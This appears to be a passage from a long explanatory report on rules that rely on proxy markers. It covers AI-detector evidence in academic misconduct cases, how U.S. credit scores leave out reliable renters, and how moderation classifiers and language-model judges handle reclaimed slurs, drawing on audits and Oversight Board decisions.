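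Schnell's own writing raised this question when he was provost of Dartmouth College and the student newspaper reported that Pangram had identified nine of his recent works as almost entirely AI-generated. According to The Floating Continent, he replied that he developed the ideas and drafts himself and used AI for language, clarity and organisation. The detector score could only suggest that he had used AI, but his own account confirmed it. A faculty committee found that he had used AI to meaningfully alter his writing and had not been forthcoming about it. He resigned in October 2026, according to *Dartmouth provost resigns after AI detector flags his writing* (Williams, 2026). His paper on detectors, *Who Wrote This?*, includes a detailed statement of what AI contributed to it.

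### Proof of authorship moves to the drafts

Students once proved authorship mostly by handing in an essay that matched no known source. Now that the finished text proves less, Times Higher Education's *Assessing students’ academic writing when AI can produce a first draft* (2026) advises teachers to ask for more of the writing process. That can mean drafts, a version history (earlier versions saved by the word processor) or a keystroke log (a record of what the student typed and when).

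Some teachers already require such records. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, Reagle describes a course in which students had to link to their version histories. An unprecedented number of students dropped out in the first week, after hearing the AI policy and how Reagle would enforce it. In January 2026, the University of Buckingham (2026) told students in its integrity training to start a study log.

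Autotypers can fake the sequence of drafts, which Goldbach calls "the one thing a paraphrasing tool cannot fake". These programs enter finished text bit by bit, as if someone were composing it. Mills (2025), in *A brief update*, describes a first-year student who presented a document history for work that clearly wasn't his. According to *AI Detection and Accountability*, he had used an autotyper.

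A version history is thus another marker that can lead to the same two kinds of error. Checking it would wrongly accept the autotyped essay, and may wrongly reject work by a student who has no history to show because they drafted on paper or pasted the final text into a new file. The University of Kentucky's teaching centre, CELT, recommends against AI detectors but warns that tracking the writing process also has risks and that extra documentation can distract students from the assignment.

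### When a student has no version history

In July 2025, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, published *AI and academic misconduct*, a set of disputes in which students offered other evidence. In one, an autistic student answered a misconduct allegation with details of preparation, planning and notes. The university's panel considered this evidence, compared the essay with the student's other work, and gave the essay zero.

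Supplying drafts doesn't always clear a student either. In another OIA case, Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism and AI checker, flagged a postgraduate's essay for AI text and hallucinated references. The student supplied earlier versions and the correct sources, but the university still upheld the allegation.

Some universities question the student in an oral examination, or viva. In one case from OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), an international student did poorly and received zero, then complained that too much time had passed since submission. The OIA found the complaint justified. According to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*, the OIA said the university had relied too heavily on the viva and hadn't given the student a fair chance to respond. In another OIA case, a student admitted in the viva to using AI without declaring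 it, and the OIA rejected the complaint.

Turnitin gave a history essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, an AI score of 100%, and the university considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student. Newby said its style reflected his learning and neurological disabilities and the tutoring he received for them, Newsday reported. In January 2026, a judge annulled the university's finding against him and ordered Adelphi to expunge his record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*).

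CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had found that Newby didn't use AI. Lawyers describe a narrower ruling. LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student* says that Adelphi's decision lacked a rational basis and that the university had not substantially followed its own procedures. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* adds that Adelphi had failed to consider Newby's evidence. The case suggests that a university has to consider a tutor's word, though it doesn't require anyone to accept it in place of a version history.

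Universities also compare an essay with a student's earlier work. Steptoe contrasts Newby's case with that of a doctoral student the University of Minnesota expelled. The professor hadn't used a detector, but had noticed ideas that the course hadn't covered and a change in the student's style. A federal court dismissed the student's claim in 2025 because the university had given proper notice, a full hearing and an appeal.

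Human suspicion is a weak substitute for a detector. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. When the officers leaned towards judging an essay AI-written, GPTZero had classified it the same way only 67.8% of the time. Comparing an essay with the writer's earlier work gives a reader more evidence, but it can count against someone who has improved or had a good tutor.

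Official advice mostly favours gathering evidence other than detector output, but doesn't rank the alternatives. *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026), a committee report from Boise State University, opposes using detector output as evidence of misconduct. Duke Kunshan University's *AI × Learning* (2026) recommends oral exams and portfolios of drafts. Kentucky's guidance suggests telling students in advance that they may have to discuss their work and perhaps revise it, but doesn't specify what a student without drafts should bring to the discussion.

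Whether a conversation can replace a version history depends on the rule's purpose. Schnell points out that an examiner can follow up a weak answer, whereas a detector has only the finished text. Follow-up questions are a good way to find out whether a student understands an argument, but they are less useful for establishing who wrote the essay, since a student can study an AI-written one until they know its argument. Goldbach objects that oral exams favour people who think quickly and speak comfortably. An oral exam would have been little use to the autistic student in the OIA's case, who had anxiety and depression, had recently been bereaved, and couldn't attend the disciplinary panel.

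## Credit records: reliable payers whom scoring models cannot see

Someone who asks an American bank for a loan may not get the chance to answer questions in person, because the bank's software first looks for a credit score, a number that predicts how likely a person is to repay. The check is meant to limit loans to people who will repay them, but it relies on a recent record of borrowing. A person who has paid rent on time for years but hasn't borrowed lately can therefore fail it.

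### From reported accounts to a score

Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on American consumers and depend on others for the information in them. According to FICO, which produces the most widely used credit scores, most lenders report each account's type, opening date, credit limit or loan amount, balance and payment history. The bureaus also collect records of bankruptcies from courts and of unpaid debts from collection agencies.

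A formula turns a credit file into a number from 300 to 850. The Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025) lists the weights in a FICO score. Payment history counts for 35%, amounts owed for 30% and the length of credit history for 15%. New credit and the mix of account types count for 10% each.

To receive a FICO score, a credit file must contain an account that has been open for at least six months and an account reported in the past six months, according to FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring*. One account can meet both conditions. VantageScore, a rival company owned by the three bureaus, has looser requirements. Its 4.0 model can produce a score from a single month of history, as Equifax's *What is the Difference between VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO Scores?* (2025) explains. It also scores files with no update in the past six months.

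Suppose Denise Carter closed her only credit card in 2020 and has borrowed nothing since. She has paid her rent on time every month for ten years, and in December 2026 she applies for a mortgage. Her result depends on which score the lender orders and whether her landlord reports the rent.

| | Landlord doesn't report the rent | Landlord reports the rent |
|---|---|---|
| Classic FICO | No score | No score |
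| FICO 10T | No score | Probably a score, after six months of reports |
| VantageScore 4.0 | Probably a score, based on the old card | Probably a score that includes the rent |

Mortgage lenders have used Classic FICO since the 1990s. It leaves rent out of the calculation, while the two newer models include it, according to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026). (Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders.)

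Carter is the same reliable tenant in all six cells. The formula works as its designers intended, but her file contains nothing about her rent. A language model judging her reliability from that file would have no more information than the formula has. Nobody has misread a rule, and no language model has read one too narrowly. A lender reads the result too literally when it treats "no score" as a reason to refuse her, much as a careless reference checker treats "not found" as "fabricated".

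### How many people have no score

In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published the best-known estimate of how many adults have no credit record: 25.9 million as of December 2010. In June 2025 it corrected that figure to 13.5 million.

Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, explain the mistake. The Bureau had subtracted the number of credit records, which it estimated from a sample, from the number of adults in the census. But the sample left out every file that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the Bureau counted the people in those files as having no record. It also made a smaller error in the opposite direction by treating files that contained only lenders' inquiries as credit records. Fixing that error alone raised the estimated share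 of adults without a record from 11.0% to 12.0%, and switching to a complete sample then lowered it to 5.8%.

| Share of adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Record too old to score | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Too little in the record to score | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| No record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

The correction lowered the share of adults without a score only slightly, from 19.3% to 18.4%. Mainly, it showed that many people the Bureau had thought had no credit file did have one, but the scoring model couldn't use it.

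By 2020 the number of adults without a credit record had fallen to 7.0 million. About 25 million more had a record but no score, according to the Federal Reserve. Carter would be among the 5.9% of adults, roughly 15 million people, whose record was too old to score. They lost the accepted sign of a reliable borrower when they stopped borrowing, though stopping doesn't make anyone a worse payer.

Kambara and Luce also describe "fragment files", which hold part of a person's history that the bureau hasn't matched to their main file. A change of surname could plausibly cause this, but they don't report how many fragments they found or what caused them. They removed suspected fragments by discarding records that disappeared within four years, so their estimates can't show how many people have a lower score or no score because part of their history is filed separately.

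### Good and bad payers without scores

Not everyone without a score is like Carter. Equifax's 2021 product sheet, *VantageScore 4.0*, gives results for about 30 million people whom the model could score but conventional models couldn't. Only 7.6 million of them scored 620 or higher, and the Federal Reserve classes scores below 620 as subprime.

FICO, which competes with VantageScore, emphasizes this point more in *Getting More Americans Into Homes Is the Goal*. It divides a later VantageScore estimate of 33 million people into 24 million who have stopped using credit, 2 million who are new to it, and 7 million whose files contain only negative information, such as debts in collection. Nobody in the last group scores above 570 under any model. FICO argues that a score based on too little data predicts poorly, which can also make loans more expensive for good borrowers.

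That is a sound reason to want more data before scoring someone, but it doesn't justify treating an unknown applicant as a bad risk. A low VantageScore also doesn't prove that a person like Carter would default, since the score may be based on a credit card she closed years ago.

Rent gives a more direct view of how these people pay. Ying Lei Toh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, used a 2024 national survey to compare renters by credit standing. As Toh (2026), in *Building Credit with Rent Data*, reports, 71.6% of renters who probably had a low score or none had not fallen behind on their rent. Among renters with high scores, the figure was 91.2%. So most of the renters whom a lender would be likely to refuse had kept up with their largest monthly bill, but they were also about three times as likely as the others to have missed a payment. (The survey asked people to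 rate their own credit scores, so the groups are approximate.)

FICO also argues that a missing score isn't what keeps people from buying homes. Of nearly two million mortgages that went to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the year to September 2025, only 1,388 lacked a Classic FICO score. But that count covers only completed loans. It leaves out people whom lenders refused or who never applied because they expected a refusal, so it can't show how many people the score requirement kept from buying.

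According to FICO, fewer than 4% of the 24 million people who have stopped using credit apply for any credit product. That could still be nearly a million people. FICO says the rest stay away by choice, which is probably true for many, but some may not apply because they expect to be turned down.

### What other payment records add

The strongest evidence that reporting rent gives people credit scores comes from a randomised trial by the Urban Institute with TransUnion, several affordable housing providers and Esusu, a company that reports rent. Tenants chose whether to take part. The researchers had some tenants' on-time payments reported immediately and the others' after four months, according to GlobeSt's *Rent Reporting Emerges as a Must-Have Amenity for Credit-Conscious Renters* (2025). Reporting led to "large, statistically significant increases" in the chance of having a VantageScore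 and of that score being at least 601.

Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the reporting caused the change. But a formula that raises scores for on-time payments will do so for anyone whose file gains such payments, whether or not that person would repay a loan. The trial shows that tenants became visible to lenders, but a different kind of study is needed to test whether their new scores accurately predict repayment.

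Results from Fannie Mae's rent programme have a similar limit. Fannie Mae's *New milestone our positive rent payment pilot* reports that by February 2023 landlords had enrolled over 160,000 rental units and about 7,000 renters had gained a first score, or roughly one for every 23 units. It also reports an average gain of 45 points, but only among people whose scores went up. By November 2023, FICO scores had risen for 58% of more than 240,000 participants, according to Hollier's *Fannie Extends Positive Rent Payment Reporting Pilot* (2023). Some of those scores would have risen without the programme. The programme also automatically removed renters who missed a payment (National Mortgage News, *Fannie Mae pilot reimburses landlords for on-time renter payment data*), so its results mostly describe people who kept paying.

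VantageScore reports in *New Analysis Finds Millions of Renters Become Mortgage Eligible* (2025) that its model identified 11% more defaults after the company added Esusu's rent data to the files of over 600,000 renters. Renters whose scores rose enough with the added data to qualify for a mortgage went on to pay about as well as others who qualified. Such results would justify counting rent, but both companies profit from rent reporting, so an independent test would carry more weight.

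According to the same analysis, landlords seldom report rent that arrives on time, but they pass unpaid rent to collection agencies, which often report it. A tenant who defaults can therefore have a rental history in their credit file while a tenant like Carter has none.

Evidence on utility bills is weaker. FinRegLab's *Utility, Telecommunications, and Rental Data in Underwriting Credit*, a review with the Urban Institute, describes how such bills can help lenders see whether applicants manage recurring expenses. The bills are therefore relevant, but a lender can't tell from this how many defaults they would predict.

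Cash-flow data, the records of money going into and out of a bank account, would cover people whose landlords and utilities report nothing. The Federal Reserve's article matches most parts of a credit score with something in a bank account. Overdrafts replace missed payments, and the age of the account replaces the length of the credit history. The article describes "invisible primes", people who are unlikely to default despite low scores and short histories, but it gives no default rates. It also warns that many models that use cash-flow data have never been through a full business cycle, so nobody knows how well they would work in a recession.

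None of these studies covers credit records from abroad. An immigrant's 20-year record of repaid loans in another country is a closer substitute for an American credit history than Carter's record is, because it covers actual borrowing. A lender still has to obtain the foreign file, confirm that it belongs to the applicant and work out what its entries mean.

### Who could lose

More complete data would hurt some people. Toh estimates that about 43% of American renters could see relatively large gains from rent reporting, because they have a low credit score or none and haven't fallen behind on rent. Another 17% have a low score or none but have fallen behind. The remaining 40% probably have high scores, which rent reporting would hardly change, although scores might drop slightly for the 3.5% of all renters who have a high score and late rent.

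If landlords report only on-time payments, the 17% with late rent could still gain a credit score or modestly improve the one they have. If landlords report late payments too, some scores would fall. The risk is greatest for renters who want more credit than mainstream lenders will give them. Toh puts 31% of them in the group with late rent, compared with 9% of other renters. They are also more often in the group likely to gain most, at 48% compared with 40%.

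These are estimates of who might be affected, since Toh had no credit files to examine. Earlier studies that Toh reviews, including the New York City Comptroller's *Rent and Credit Report*, found that reporting raised some low scores but not all, and that many of those that rose were still subprime. A tenant whose score falls can be refused housing as well as a loan, because landlords also read credit reports.

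In *Even the Catch-22s Come with Catch-22s* (2022), the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, describes how a record meant to help tenants borrow can make it harder for them to rent. It quotes someone who saw people with decent credit scores automatically turned down for housing over a past rent delinquency, sometimes a single payment 30 days late. Between 6 million and 13 million households were behind on rent at various times during the pandemic. In September 2020, about one in four Black and Asian renters said they weren't caught up, compared with one in nine white renters.

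Reporting only on-time payments avoids most of this harm, and most government efforts have favoured it. But it gives lenders less information, and the protection may weaken as reporting spreads. If nearly every tenant's file showed 12 on-time payments a year, a lender could guess that a tenant with nine had missed three or paid them late.

Privacy is a larger concern with bank data than with rent. A rent report only needs to show whether a payment arrived, while a full list of transactions also reveals what someone buys. Consumers usually have to give permission, but that is a limited safeguard if the alternative is no loan. Federal Reserve staff add that some people may not understand how their spending affects a lender's decision. A lender could reduce the intrusion by asking only for summary figures, such as the average balance and the number of overdrafts.

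Some lenders could go further and use social media posts or the type of phone an applicant owns. These may correlate with repayment but have no obvious connection with it. They would also be poor replacements for an outdated marker, because the correlation could disappear when fashions in phones changed.

### Mortgage lending in late 2026

After a long delay, American mortgage lending is moving to credit scores that can count rent. For nearly 30 years, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have required lenders to supply Classic FICO scores when available. They and their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), began work on a replacement in 2014. In 2018 Congress passed a law on competition between credit scores, and in 2022 FHFA approved VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T.

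Lenders could not use either straight away. In April 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac announced that they would accept VantageScore 4.0 from 21 approved lenders, according to MBA Newslink's *Breaking Advocacy Update*. FHFA opened the model to all their lenders in September. In October, it accounted for more than 20% of newly securitised mortgages, up from 5% a month earlier, according to company figures in Rodriguez (2026), *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*.

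FICO 10T will take longer. *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026) reports that on 24 November FHFA set targets of a pilot in December 2027 and general use in September 2028, when it plans to retire Classic FICO. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, will accept both newer scores from 1 January 2027, according to *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Liezel Once, 2026).

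The new models count rent only if it is in the credit file, and in a TransUnion survey that Toh cites, only 13% of renters had their rent reported in 2025. So most renters have no rent data for the models to count, although FHFA's director, William Pulte, said in April that the models were helping "millions of Americans who responsibly pay rent" to qualify for mortgages, as quoted in FHFA's *Homebuying Advances Into New Era of Credit Score Competition*. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's underwriting software already considers rent when it is available, but that doesn't help tenants whose landlords don't report it.

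The change also creates a new way to make mistakes. Lenders may choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 for each loan and can look at both before deciding. Since September, the same fee table has applied to both scores. Desmond Smith, an executive at the lender United Wholesale Mortgage, told Once's publication that borrowers with, for example, a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708 save thousands of dollars if the lender uses the VantageScore.

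Some of those borrowers are probably better risks than Classic FICO suggests. But choosing the higher of two imperfect scores also lets in more people who will default. Suppose that each score wrongly fails 20% of good borrowers and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones, and that their errors are independent. If a pass on either score is enough, the results are

false rejections = 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

false acceptances = 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36%

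Real scores draw on the same files and tend to have the same errors, so both changes would be smaller. Any rule that accepts a second marker without checking it involves this trade-off.

The newer model can also hurt borrowers. Ali Ault, a loan originator, told the same publication that people with long credit histories may score lower under VantageScore than under Classic FICO. FICO calculates that 33% of first-time buyers in Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's historical data would move to a more expensive pricing tier under VantageScore, its rival's model.

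Each company also has evidence that its own model predicts better. In *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics*, a study FICO paid for, Glowacki and Huff (2026) found that FICO 10T outperformed VantageScore 4.0 on every measure and type of mortgage they tested. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac consider both models more predictive than Classic FICO. But tests on past mortgages can't settle how well either model predicts whether people like Carter will repay, because almost everyone in those data already had a Classic FICO score. Similarly, testing a reference checker only on works that a database already lists can't settle how well it handles unlisted ones.

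### What an applicant can ask a lender to consider

Under Regulation B, which implements the federal law against discrimination in lending, Carter can present her rent payments herself instead of waiting for her landlord to report them. Section 1002.6(b)(6)(ii) requires a lender that considers credit history to also consider, at the applicant's request, any information that "tends to indicate" that the history "does not accurately reflect the applicant's creditworthiness". The CFPB's current text, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, uses the same words as the 2014 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations.

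She could bring ten years of bank statements and a letter from her landlord. The provision requires the lender to consider this evidence, but the lender may still turn her down. Substantial compliance in the law of wills likewise requires a further look at the evidence without guaranteeing a particular result.

However, the official comment on the rule lets lenders restrict the types of credit history they consider, as long as they apply the same restrictions to everyone. If an applicant asks, they must still consider unreported information of any type they would accept from a credit bureau. A lender that counts reported rent must look at Carter's unreported rent if she asks. One that never counts rent could cite the comment to justify ignoring it, though Carter could reply that the regulation itself covers "any information".

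The new mortgage scores may strengthen her position. A lender that uses VantageScore 4.0 arguably already considers rent, since the model includes rent payments whenever a bureau has them. By similar reasoning, a lender that counts American credit cards might have to look at an immigrant's card statements from abroad. Both are interpretations of the comment, and a lender could dispute them.

Under another paragraph of the rule, a lender must consider an account reported in the name of an applicant's spouse or former spouse if the applicant asks and can show that the account accurately reflects their own creditworthiness. This could help a divorced woman who made the payments on her ex-husband's loan. It doesn't cover a credit file that split when a woman changed her own name, though she could use the missing part to show that her visible history is misleading.

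These rights help only individual applicants who know to ask. The current Regulation B also states that the law does not provide for an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its results for a group. An applicant therefore can't rely on the regulation to challenge a scoring model just because it leaves out more renters of one race than another.

Someone at the bank also has to read what the applicant brings. The Federal Reserve's staff explain that lenders have long examined this kind of evidence for mortgages and business loans, which are large enough to justify the work. On a $500 loan repaid in three instalments at 36% a year, the lender earns about $30, too little to pay someone to read ten years of bank statements.

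## Content moderation: audits against community judgment and decisions on appeal

Social media companies have even less time for each decision than a lender has for a $500 loan. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people posted hundreds of billions of items on its platforms Facebook and Instagram that quarter. Meta removed less than 1% of them. Software now makes most moderation decisions.

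A typical moderation rule bans slurs to protect people from attacks on their race, sexuality or other characteristics. The marker of compliance is the absence of certain words. But members of a group often reclaim a slur by using it among themselves with pride or affection. Removing a post that uses the word this way is a false rejection, because the post attacks nobody, while leaving up a post that uses it as an insult is a false acceptance.

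### Three ways to check a post

The simplest check uses a word list. A program flags every post that contains a listed word, even if the author is quoting an insult to condemn it, and misses insults that people have deliberately misspelt. A more flexible check uses a classifier, which developers train on posts that people have labelled. It estimates how likely a new post is to break the rule, and the company removes the post or sends it to a person if the estimate is above a chosen threshold. A classifier can take surrounding words into account, but only in ways it learned from its training examples, so it may treat a new use of an old word like the old use.

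The choice of threshold also affects how many permitted posts are removed. The Oversight Board, an independent body of human rights experts that rules on appeals against Meta's decisions, gives an example in its paper *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered its thresholds for removing posts from Israel and Gaza. Its software then caught more violations but also removed many permitted posts about the war. One of these, the subject of the Board's Al-Shifa Hospital case, showed a strike in Gaza. A classifier score decided both the removal and the user's appeal, without human review.

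Image banks store decisions that people have already made. As the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains, a reviewer picks an image, and software converts it into a string of data called a hash. The software then compares other images on the platform with that hash. Depending on the bank, it can delete a matching image, add a warning screen or leave the image alone. The hash doesn't record the caption or the reason for the original decision, so the same decision can apply to every copy, whatever people use the image to say.

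A language model judge reads the written policy together with the post, so it could in principle recognise an exception for reclaimed words. But the policy has to include the exception, and the model has to receive the relevant context and apply the exception correctly. Any of these can fail, and Weng and colleagues found that verdicts can change even when only the policy's phrasing changes.

### How eight systems judged 300 posts

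Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI systems on 300 posts containing slurs, 100 each for the n-word (against Black people), the f-word (against gay men) and the b-word (against women). At least five members of the targeted community had labelled each post. They were asked to assume that the author belonged to their community and to judge whether the post reclaimed the slur. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, and the researchers counted the rest as derogatory.

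Four of the systems are specialised moderation tools: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. The other four are general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat. For comparison, the researchers included Perspective API, an older, widely used classifier that is due to close.

They measured agreement with the community's labels by Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

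κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. If a system called 59% of posts reclaimed, as the community did, it would agree with the community on about 52% of posts by chance. A kappa of 0.30 would then mean agreement on about 66% of posts, and −0.10 would mean about 47%.

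Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, almost every score was negative, and the best, from Llama 3.1, was only 0.04. These scores suggest that none of the systems could reliably tell the two uses of the n-word apart. The negative scores don't prove that the systems did worse than guessing, because with 100 posts per slur, kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its accuracy was 37%, or about 111 correct verdicts out of 300, and these must all have been on the roughly 123 derogatory posts, so it flagged about 90% of those. But WildGuard's developers built it to check requests to chatbots, and these posts weren't requests. The result shows that it is the wrong tool for this job, which is useful to know because platforms increasingly reuse such systems, as Chance and Chang point out.

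Llama Guard 3's errors are harder to excuse. Its hate category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. Read faithfully, that excludes a friendly greeting between members of the same group. Yet the model flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates and mostly put them in the same hate category as the insults. In the guide dog experiments, following the rule's wording went against its purpose. Here both the wording and the purpose supported allowing the reclaimed uses, but the model still seems to have reacted to the slur itself.

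Omni-Moderation often gave reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment, yet it scored many derogatory uses of the b-word close to zero for hate. The specialised tools as a group did no better than the general-purpose models.

These figures probably don't describe the best current systems. Most of the eight models came out in 2024, and six are small enough to run on a single good graphics card. The posts may also be harder to classify than usual. The researchers took 146 from Twitter and 141 from DynaHate, a dataset with many entries that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. The community's labels are majority votes on questions its members often disagreed about, so even a very good system couldn't match every annotator.

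### What happened when the prompt defined reclaimed use

Chance and Chang tested whether explaining reclaimed language in the prompt helps models recognise it. They compared a short prompt, which only asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, with a longer one that defined both terms. The definitions brought the labels of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 closer to the community's but made those of Llama 3.1 and WildChat worse.

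The longer prompt also told the models to act as an expert in sociolinguistics instead of a content moderation assistant, and to assume that the author belonged to the community. The annotators had made the same assumption, but the short prompt didn't mention it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from giving the models the same assumption as the annotators. A platform can't easily make this assumption, because it usually doesn't know who the author is, and an attacker would benefit from it too.

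Models that could write out their reasons cited details such as emoji and hashtags when given the short prompt, but began to repeat the definitions when given the longer one. For all three slurs, "identity" became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a post was reclaimed. "Reclamatory", which appears only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why uses of the n-word were derogatory. An operator can't assume from such an explanation that the definition guided the verdict.

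The researchers also asked the models how each slur was used in its post, choosing from eight options such as quotation, sarcasm and counter-speech. Random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Model | Correct with the short prompt | Correct with definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% |
| Omni-Moderation | 30% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 | 23% | 30% |
| WildChat | 28% | 5% |

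WildChat fell below chance because it started to give the same three answers whatever the post. Gemma 2 improved overall but dropped from 41% to 23% on the b-word. (Omni-Moderation's figures are hard to interpret, since OpenAI offers it as a service that returns scores, not written answers.)

ShieldGemma appeared to benefit greatly from a change to its policy. It returns a probability that a post breaks a written policy, and Chance and Chang counted anything above 0.5 as derogatory. They then added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score, which combines two measures of how well it identified reclaimed posts, rose from 0.45 to 0.64:

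F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of passed posts that were reclaimed, and R is the share of reclaimed posts that were passed. The increase proves little when compared with the results of a program that passes posts at random. That program's P would be about 0.59, because 59% of all the posts are reclaimed, and its R would equal the share of posts it passed.

| Share of posts passed at random | F1 |
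|---|---|
| 36% | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.74 |

This program could match ShieldGemma's gain by becoming more lenient, and could beat it by passing every post. ShieldGemma's scores show that it did become more lenient. The new statement lowered the probability of a violation that it assigned by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. A reclaimed post that had scored 0.60 would now score 0.47, and a derogatory post that had scored 0.55 would now score 0.49, so both would pass.

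Chance and Chang conclude that the model became less sensitive without becoming better at distinguishing reclaimed uses from insults. The results for the n-word fit that conclusion, with scores falling by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for insults. So do the results for the b-word, where scores fell slightly more for insults. The conclusion may be too harsh for the f-word, which probably accounts for most of the overall difference between 0.13 and 0.06. A platform that adopted the amended policy would wrongly reject fewer posts but leave up more abuse.

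The researchers tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard only in their standard form, and argue that tools with fixed policies can't be corrected through the prompt. The argument may not apply to Llama Guard, whose original version let users change the categories in its prompt. The researchers also tried only one set of definitions. Examples from the community, or training on such cases, might work better.

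### A cartoon in an image bank

Auditors check every post in a sample, so they can calculate error rates, but only for that sample. Appeals can't be used to calculate rates, because users choose whether to appeal and the Board then picks a few cases out of many. The Board can, however, question Meta about its internal systems, so its decisions can explain how a particular error happened.

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person lying on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in a bank meant for images linked to criminal organisations. A reviewer had added the cartoon by mistake, even though Meta's procedure required two reviewers to agree. When the user appealed, Meta kept the post down but cited its rule on incitement to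 violence instead.

Meta had used the bank to remove other copies too. According to the Oversight Board, users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals (98%). The other five appeals failed although they concerned the same cartoon. Meta's monitoring system had detected the successful appeals and alerted its engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later. Meta took it out and reversed the remaining removals only after the Board selected the case.

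The 98% covers only people who appealed. Meta told the Board how many copies it had removed in total but didn't let it publish the number, so outsiders can't tell how many users didn't appeal. The case shows that individual appeals can succeed without correcting the cause. The Board recommended that a high rate of successful appeals trigger a new review of the banked image. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that would use appeals to find such patterns.

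### Exceptions that existed but didn't apply

The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* concerns a post that Meta removed even though its rules allowed it. In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil shared eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms for Pink October, an awareness campaign. Five showed uncovered nipples. The company, then called Facebook, banned such images but made an explicit exception for breast cancer awareness. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post because the system failed to recognise the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" on the image. The company restored the post in December, after the campaign had ended.

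Meta responded by improving how Instagram detects text about breast cancer. In 30 days in early 2023, this sent an additional 2,500 posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. Meta doesn't report how many of them the reviewers allowed, so the number of prevented errors is unknown, but the figure suggests that the Brazilian post was not an isolated case.

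In another case, the reviewers' instructions no longer included the exception. Abdullah Öcalan is a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, an armed group that the United States and the European Union class as a terrorist organisation. Turkey has held him in an island prison since 1999. Facebook banned support for him, but in 2017 it wrote internal guidance that let people discuss his prison conditions. According to the Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation*, Facebook changed its review system in 2018 and didn't carry the guidance over.

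Nobody at the company noticed for about three years that the guidance was missing. In January 2021, an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Öcalan and called for a conversation about ending his solitary confinement. A moderator removed the post, and a second agreed. The company found the missing guidance only when it had to explain the removal to the Board, and it restored the post in April. It said it couldn't work out how many other posts it had removed in the meantime.

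The guidance had always been secret, so users couldn't point out that moderators were ignoring it. Classifiers may also have prolonged the damage if they were trained on removals that resulted from the missing guidance. The Oversight Board recommended that the company check for this and, where necessary, stop using those removals for training. Otherwise, the classifiers would retain the mistake even after the company restored the exception for human reviewers.

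Reviewers can also miss context because of how a platform shows them posts. In January 2025, an Instagram user in Argentina published a poem about political apathy as a series of eight images. The second contained slurs for gay men and trans women in a line about people who don't feel affected by politics. Meta's software sent that image to a moderator, who couldn't see the other seven and removed it. A second reviewer upheld the decision. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* calls it "virtually impossible" to judge the slurs correctly without the rest of the poem. A language model would have the same problem if the platform sent it only the second image.

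A similar series from Brazil paid tribute to older lesbian couples whom people used to call close friends. Two of its images contained a reclaimed slur, but Meta removed a different image, which contained no slur. The Oversight Board overturned the removal in *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* on 28 April 2026 (Meta, *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, 2026).

### Reclaimed words in five countries

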